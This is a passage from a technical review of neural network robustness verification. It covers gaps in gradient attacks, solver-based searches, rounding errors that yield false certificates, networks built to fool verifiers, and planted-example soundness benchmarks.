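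Wang and colleagues compared the attacks on three adversarially trained networks, using 1,024 MNIST test images and a radius of 0.3. The numbers are the percentages of images on which each attack succeeded.

| Network | PGD | CW | Interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 512 | 39.2 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Five hidden layers of 2,048 | 34.4 | 32.2 | 44.4 |
| Convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues | 7.2 | 7.3 | 11.6 |

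PGD therefore missed at least 30%, 23% and 38% of the images that had an adversarial example on the three networks. On the first two, all the attacks had the same running time, which allowed PGD about 7,200 and 42,000 iterations, so those gaps are less likely to be due to too little computation. The paper reports an average relative improvement over PGD of 47%, but the success rates in its table imply about 45%.

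For the third result, ordinary restarts may be enough to get most of the interval attack's advantage. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their network with 100 PGD steps and 20 restarts, the error reached 10.7%, close to the interval attack's 11.6%. The 0.9-point difference could easily be due to which images were in the sample of only 1,024. Wang and colleagues had no exact results for any of the three networks, so their experiment shows that PGD left a gap but not how much of it the interval attack closed.

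### Looking for solutions that satisfy every ReLU

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, tested whether a solver-based search could improve on AutoAttack. Their method, DeepSoI, starts from the triangle relaxation, which allows a ReLU's output $h$ to differ from its true value $\max(0, z)$. For each ReLU, they measure the error

$$E = \min(h - z,\; h)$$

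The error of a ReLU in the relaxation, $\min(h - z, h)$, is zero exactly when its output $h$ has the true value for the weighted sum $z$. In the certificate worked by hand earlier, the relaxation used $h = 0.4$ where $z = -0.2$ and the true output was 0, so the error was $\min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4$. If the errors of all the ReLUs add up to zero and the network's output is a misclassification, the solution is a real adversarial example.

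The sum is hard to minimise directly because the formula contains a minimum. Once DeepSoI chooses either $h - z$ or $h$ for every ReLU, the sum is linear and an LP solver can minimise it. DeepSoI then changes the choice for one randomly selected ReLU at a time. It always accepts a change that lowers the sum and sometimes accepts one that raises it, so it can leave a local minimum. It accepts an increase of 0.1 with a probability of about 37%.

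Wu and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a complete search using DeepSoI on three MNIST networks, which had two, four and six hidden layers of 256 units. For each network, they took 40 correctly classified images and used AutoAttack to find the smallest perturbation it could. They then used the complete search to look for an adversarial example at a radius 2% smaller, and repeated this until the search proved that none existed or reached a 30-minute limit.

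The search found a closer adversarial example than AutoAttack did in 53.3% of the 120 cases. In these cases, it reduced the distance by 26.3% on average and by 58% at most. The nearest example could be closer still, because the search considered only the wrong class that AutoAttack had reached and sometimes ran out of time.

This looks much worse for AutoAttack than Zhang and colleagues' results on network A, where the combined attacks missed at most 3% of the attackable images. Both results can be true, because a large overshoot often makes no difference at a fixed radius. Zhang and colleagues also added two PGD attacks with 500 restarts each. The size of the overshoot is still surprising, because Marro and Lombardi's combination of seven attacks overshot by only 4.1% on small MNIST networks. Wu and colleagues don't say how finely they varied the radius when running AutoAttack, and a coarse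 search could explain part of the difference.

### Newer searches

Recent work has concentrated on making complete verifiers find adversarial examples sooner. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, introduced Oliva, which first examines the regions that seem most likely to contain an adversarial example, based on their lower bound and how many splits produced them. One version always follows the more promising branch, and another sometimes follows the less promising one, especially early in the search. Unlike BaB-Attack, Oliva keeps the regions it postpones, so it can still prove robustness if it finishes checking them all.

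On 690 problems from five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method's largest gains over ordinary branch and bound were on images that had an adversarial example. On one CIFAR-10 network, the randomised version solved 159 of 173 problems within 1,000 seconds each, while α,β-CROWN solved 58. The machine had eight processor cores, and the paper mentions no GPU. α,β-CROWN was designed for GPUs, so the comparison probably understates how well it normally performs.

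Random choices helped Oliva on some images for the same reason that restarts help PGD. ABONN, an earlier method from *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), explores the tree in a fixed way. On one image, ABONN found no adversarial example even when allowed to run past the 1,000-second limit, but repeated runs of Oliva found one.

Oliva's experiments compare it only with other verifiers, not with AutoAttack, so a gradient attack might have found some of its adversarial examples in seconds. Running AutoAttack and PGD with many restarts on the same problems would show how many of Oliva's examples gradient attacks miss.

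## When the exact result can itself be wrong

The counts of PGD's misses in the earlier sections assume that the complete verifiers were right. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it, but no single image can confirm a certificate, so trusting a certificate means trusting the verifier's whole search. This is why *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes proving safety as a greater challenge than proving a violation.

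Verifier errors therefore mostly make PGD look better than it is. If a verifier finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, and the network does misclassify it, the miss is certain. A false certificate, however, leaves a miss uncounted. On the small certified network at a radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier found 249 attackable digits, of which PGD missed 27, and certified 9,562 others. If ten of those certificates were false, PGD would have missed 37 of 259 attackable digits, or 14% instead of 11%.

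Even checking an adversarial example takes some care. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition accepted examples slightly outside the allowed inputs, so one verifier could correctly prove that an image was robust while another got credit for an adversarial example. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 edition allowed no such tolerance on the input. The organisers also ran every example on one fixed version of the software. If an example caused a misclassification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they gave it full points but did not treat it as evidence against another verifier's certificate.

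### Rounding in the solver and in the network

Computers usually store a number to about 16 significant digits (double precision) or 7 (single precision) and round after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$. Evaluating this from left to right in double precision gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of $10^{20}$. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives the correct answer, 2020.

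A mixed-integer program describes a network that computes with unlimited precision. The solver approximates this network, because it rounds its calculations and accepts solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount. The deployed network rounds too, often in single precision, and different software adds the terms of a weighted sum in different orders. These discrepancies are normally far too small to matter, and they can make a certificate false only if the lowest margin in the perturbation ball is very close to zero.

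### Adversarial examples for certified images

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases on two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They trained both with the method of Xiao and colleagues and used MIPVerify as the verifier. Their search had three steps:

1. Darken a certified image until MIPVerify only just certifies it, so that the lowest margin in its ball is barely above zero.
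2. Use the verifier to find a point in the ball where the margin is almost at its lowest.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels of that point, and keep those that lower the margin as the real software computes it. If the margin falls below zero, the certified image has an adversarial example.

They took 32 images from each data set and tested five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. It succeeded in half of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. Some searches failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before it found a point close enough to zero.

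The success rate does not estimate how many certificates are false on an ordinary test set, because Jia and Rinard deliberately made every image a borderline case. The largest margin that their random changes overcame was 0.00032. If the lowest margins of 10,000 test images were spread evenly over an interval of width 1 around zero, only about three would be positive and below 0.00032. Rounding errors of this size could hide a few of PGD's misses but could not account for much of a gap of several hundred images.

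Other numerical failures may be larger. Jia and Rinard mention that other researchers had seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks. MIPVerify had also returned "not a number" on some networks with weights removed.

Rounding errors are less likely to cause false certificates from incomplete verifiers because their bounds are loose. If a loose lower bound on the margin is above zero, the real margin is usually well above that bound. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, whereas MIPVerify certified every image in both sets. Jia and Rinard were still able to get a false certificate from CROWN, but only by designing a network for the purpose.

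*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports attacks that start from unaltered images and work on ordinary networks. The attacks search just inside a certified l2 radius. On an MNIST network certified with the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, they found adversarial examples for up to 15% of images. This figure depends on measuring the perturbation's size in rounded arithmetic. When the true size had to be within the radius, success rates were lower but still above zero. The paper also uses a borderline radius for each image, so the share of false certificates should be much smaller at a fixed radius such as 0.1.

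### Networks designed to pass verification

Zombori and colleagues considered an attacker who designs the network and then submits it for verification. They added a few units in which two huge numbers cancel and leave a small one. The network adds the numbers in an order that preserves the small one, but rounding removes it in the solver's calculations. The units therefore act as a hidden switch in the real network but seem to do nothing in the verifier's model of it.

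They built this switch into the small certified network for which Tjeng and colleagues had found an exact adversarial error of 4.38%. A faint mark on the image activates the switch, which changes the network's prediction to the next digit. The mark fits within the perturbation ball of every test image, so the true adversarial error was 100%, but MIPVerify still gave 4.38%. On their simplest test networks, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK all failed in every configuration they tried.

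Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by a tiny fraction of its value, such as a billionth. The two huge numbers then no longer cancel exactly, and the switch no longer depends on rounding. About half the time, the switch stays off permanently, which makes it harmless. Otherwise it still works, but the verifier can detect it. In one network where it still worked, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 98.3% of the test digits. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks are possible, so this remedy may not protect against all of them.

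A control experiment with this remedy also supports the exact results on ordinary networks. Zombori and colleagues applied the random changes to the original network, without the switch, and verified it again. With changes of up to a billionth or a millionth, the verifier gave the same answer for every test digit. With changes of up to a thousandth, the adversarial error was 4.37% instead of 4.38%. So hardly any of the answers depended on the last digits of a calculation. The experiment would not reveal a programming error that affected every run in the same way.

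### Remedies for rounding errors

Verifying a slightly larger ball than necessary, for example certifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, may remove most borderline cases on a network that nobody designed to exploit rounding. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee, because a network's weights can magnify rounding errors by any amount. Jin and colleagues found that the necessary safety margin depends on the data and the model, and that some of their attacks would succeed even with the radius reduced by 0.1.

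Exact arithmetic with fractions would remove the solver's rounding errors, but it would probably be slow, and the bounds on each ReLU's input would have to be computed exactly too. The deployed network would also have to use exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that supported this.

Directed rounding is more practical. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding can loosen a bound but never make it wrong. Jin and colleagues propose a defence of this kind for computing certified radii. To cover the network's own rounding, the verifier must also model how the network's software performs each sum, so switching to faster software can invalidate the certificate.

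Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and outputs to multiples of fixed numbers. If the spacing between possible results is more than twice the largest rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the error. Binarized networks are an extreme case of this, so rounding error does not affect the large attack gaps that Jia and Rinard measured on them.

### Testing verifiers with planted adversarial examples

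Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Researchers often look for these by comparing verifiers, but this exposes a false certificate only if another program finds an adversarial example. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou certified every problem in a set based on vision transformers, a type of image network. No other participant found an adversarial example for any of the problems, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

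Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, give this story as the reason for their test, which uses images with known adversarial examples that attacks can't find. They trained 26 small networks on random points with 10, 25 or 75 input values, randomly labelled with one of two classes. The perturbation radius was 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, they chose ten points and planted one adversarial example in each point's ball. Every input value of a planted example differs from the original by at least 98% of the radius, so the example is close to a corner of the ball.

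The training loss had two parts. The first trained the network to misclassify the planted examples by only a small margin, because a large margin made them easier for attacks to find. The second was adversarial training on all the points, to make the network classify the rest of each ball correctly. These aims conflict, and training against only the latest PGD perturbation tended to undo earlier progress. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on up to 300 recent perturbations of each point at once. In a test on four network settings, training on only the latest perturbation produced no hidden examples.

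Zhou and colleagues then attacked every planted point using PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and using AutoAttack. Both attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted examples. On two networks, they also used PGD to estimate how far a planted example was from the nearest correctly classified point. The average distances were 0.00026 at a radius of 0.5 and 0.00073 at a radius of 0.2. The planted examples thus lie very close to the decision boundary, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

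Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the surviving examples, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The last column gives the best result of any verifier version, averaged over the networks of one architecture. If a row covers several architectures, the column gives the highest of these averages.

| Type of network | Networks | Surviving planted examples | Verifiers that gave false certificates | Highest average share found |
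|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 12 | 106 | none | 3.6% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 4 | 31 | none | 25% |
| Convolutional with average pooling, ReLU | 4 | 20 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT | 25% |
| Convolutional, tanh | 2 | 18 | Marabou (2023 version) | 0% |
| Convolutional, sigmoid | 2 | 11 | none | 65% |
| Vision transformer | 2 | 20 | Marabou (2023 version) | 0% |

The 65% overstates the success on sigmoid networks because one of the two had only one surviving example. On most of the other networks, the verifiers usually timed out before finding the planted example.

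None of the verifiers gave a false certificate on the standard convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, which are the closest to those used to count PGD's misses. But on two of the networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN falsely certified all ten planted points when it split on ReLUs.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used the same library to compute bounds, so their agreement was not independent evidence that a point was robust. The library made an error with some average-pooling layers. Such a layer averages the values in a small patch, then moves the patch by a distance called the stride and repeats. The library assumed that the stride always equalled the patch width, and when it did not, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since corrected the error. The cause of Marabou's false certificates is still unknown, though Marabou's developers suspect a problem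 in how it works with part of Gurobi.

Passing the test does not prove that a verifier is sound. To see how sensitive the test was, Zhou and colleagues added errors to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks. In one experiment, they shrank the ball and the bounds on the hidden units, and no false certificate appeared until the reduction was at least 26%. In another, they made the verifiers discard some new regions without checking them. The first false certificate appeared only when 38% of new regions were discarded. Much smaller errors could affect real results without showing up on those networks.

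Verifiers have since improved at finding planted adversarial examples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists one verifier that solved all 20 SoundnessBench problems numbered 30 to 49, 19 of which had an adversarial example, in about two minutes or less each. Two other verifiers received penalties for wrong answers, one on 4 of these problems and the other on 11.

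### What the planted examples say about PGD

All 206 surviving points had an adversarial example, so PGD can fail even with five million gradient steps per image. Most verifiers left most of these points undecided. If someone may have designed a network to hide its failures, a failed attack combined with an unfinished proof is therefore weak evidence that the network is robust.

These examples provide little evidence of how often PGD fails on naturally trained networks. Zhou and colleagues trained the networks to hide these examples from PGD and then removed every example that an attack found, so PGD's failure rate on the rest is 100% by construction. The inputs were also random points with random labels. Networks trained on real images aren't deliberately trained to have tiny misclassified pockets near the corners of the ball, although some may arise by accident. Exact results on ordinary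 test sets are still the best evidence of how often they do.

### Time limits and the choice of solver

A verifier that runs out of time doesn't give a wrong answer, but it can leave the size of the attack gap unclear. Tjeng and colleagues verified their small certified network at a radius of 0.1 with the commercial solver Gurobi and the free solvers Cbc and GLPK. The network's error under PGD was 4.11%.

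| Solver | Exact error lies between | Undecided digits | Mean seconds per digit | Digits that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% (exact) | 0 | 3.5 | 27 |
| Cbc | 4.30% and 4.82% | 52 | 18.9 | 19 to 71 |
| GLPK | 3.50% and 7.30% | 380 | 35.8 | 0 to 319 |

With GLPK, the verifier found adversarial examples for fewer digits than PGD did. A researcher with only this solver could not have said whether PGD missed any. Gurobi's result lies inside the ranges from both other solvers. Because the solvers are separate programs, this is a check on Gurobi's certificates, but only a mild one, since all three used the same program to build the constraints and an error there would affect every solver.

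### Proofs that a separate program can check

Checking a verifier's entire code is close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). A proof-producing verifier avoids this by writing out a proof with each certificate. A much simpler program can check the proof, so people have to trust only that program.

The proofs rely on the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, the lemma guarantees that some weighted combination of them gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0.5 < 0. Finding the weights may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

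The certificate worked by hand earlier makes a short example. The margin was $0.3 + p - q$, and the verifier split the interval at $x = 0.2$. In the upper part, an adversarial example would have to satisfy

$$p = x, \qquad q = x - 0.2, \qquad 0.3 + p - q < 0$$

Combining these constraints cancels $x$ and leaves $0.5 < 0$. In the lower part, $q = 0$ and $p \ge 0$, so the same condition gives $0.3 < 0$. The proof consists of the split and the weights for each part. However the verifier found the weights, the proof is valid if the checker confirms that the two parts cover the whole interval and that each combination is a contradiction.

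Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce proofs of this kind, with a tree that records its splits. Researchers have built a formally verified checker for these proofs, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls the first for neural network verification. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format in which the weights are exact fractions, so a checker that uses exact arithmetic can catch any rounding error in the solver that affects the proof.

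The main obstacle to producing proofs is the computing resources they require. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that large proofs use a lot of memory and that verifiers have to switch off some of their optimisations to produce them. It suggests proving robustness on a simplified network, with a second proof that the result carries over to the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead removes steps that the final proof doesn't need. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer.

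Proofs are not yet standard, and Ladner and colleagues describe a requirement for them in the competition as a longer-term goal. Without proofs, the organisers settle a disagreement between verifiers by checking whether the one that reported a violation supplied a valid adversarial example. In the main track of the 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN solved more than 3,000 problems, and the organisers counted one of its results as incorrect or missing an adversarial example. NeuralSAT had 94 such results.

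A valid proof can also support a false certificate if it starts from constraints that don't match the network. A checker that built its own constraints from the network file could have caught the average-pooling error, but one that accepted constraints with the same wrong stride would have approved the false certificates. Even a correct proof in exact arithmetic doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. If the lowest margin in an image's ball is a millionth, rounding may still cause the deployed network to misclassify a point there.
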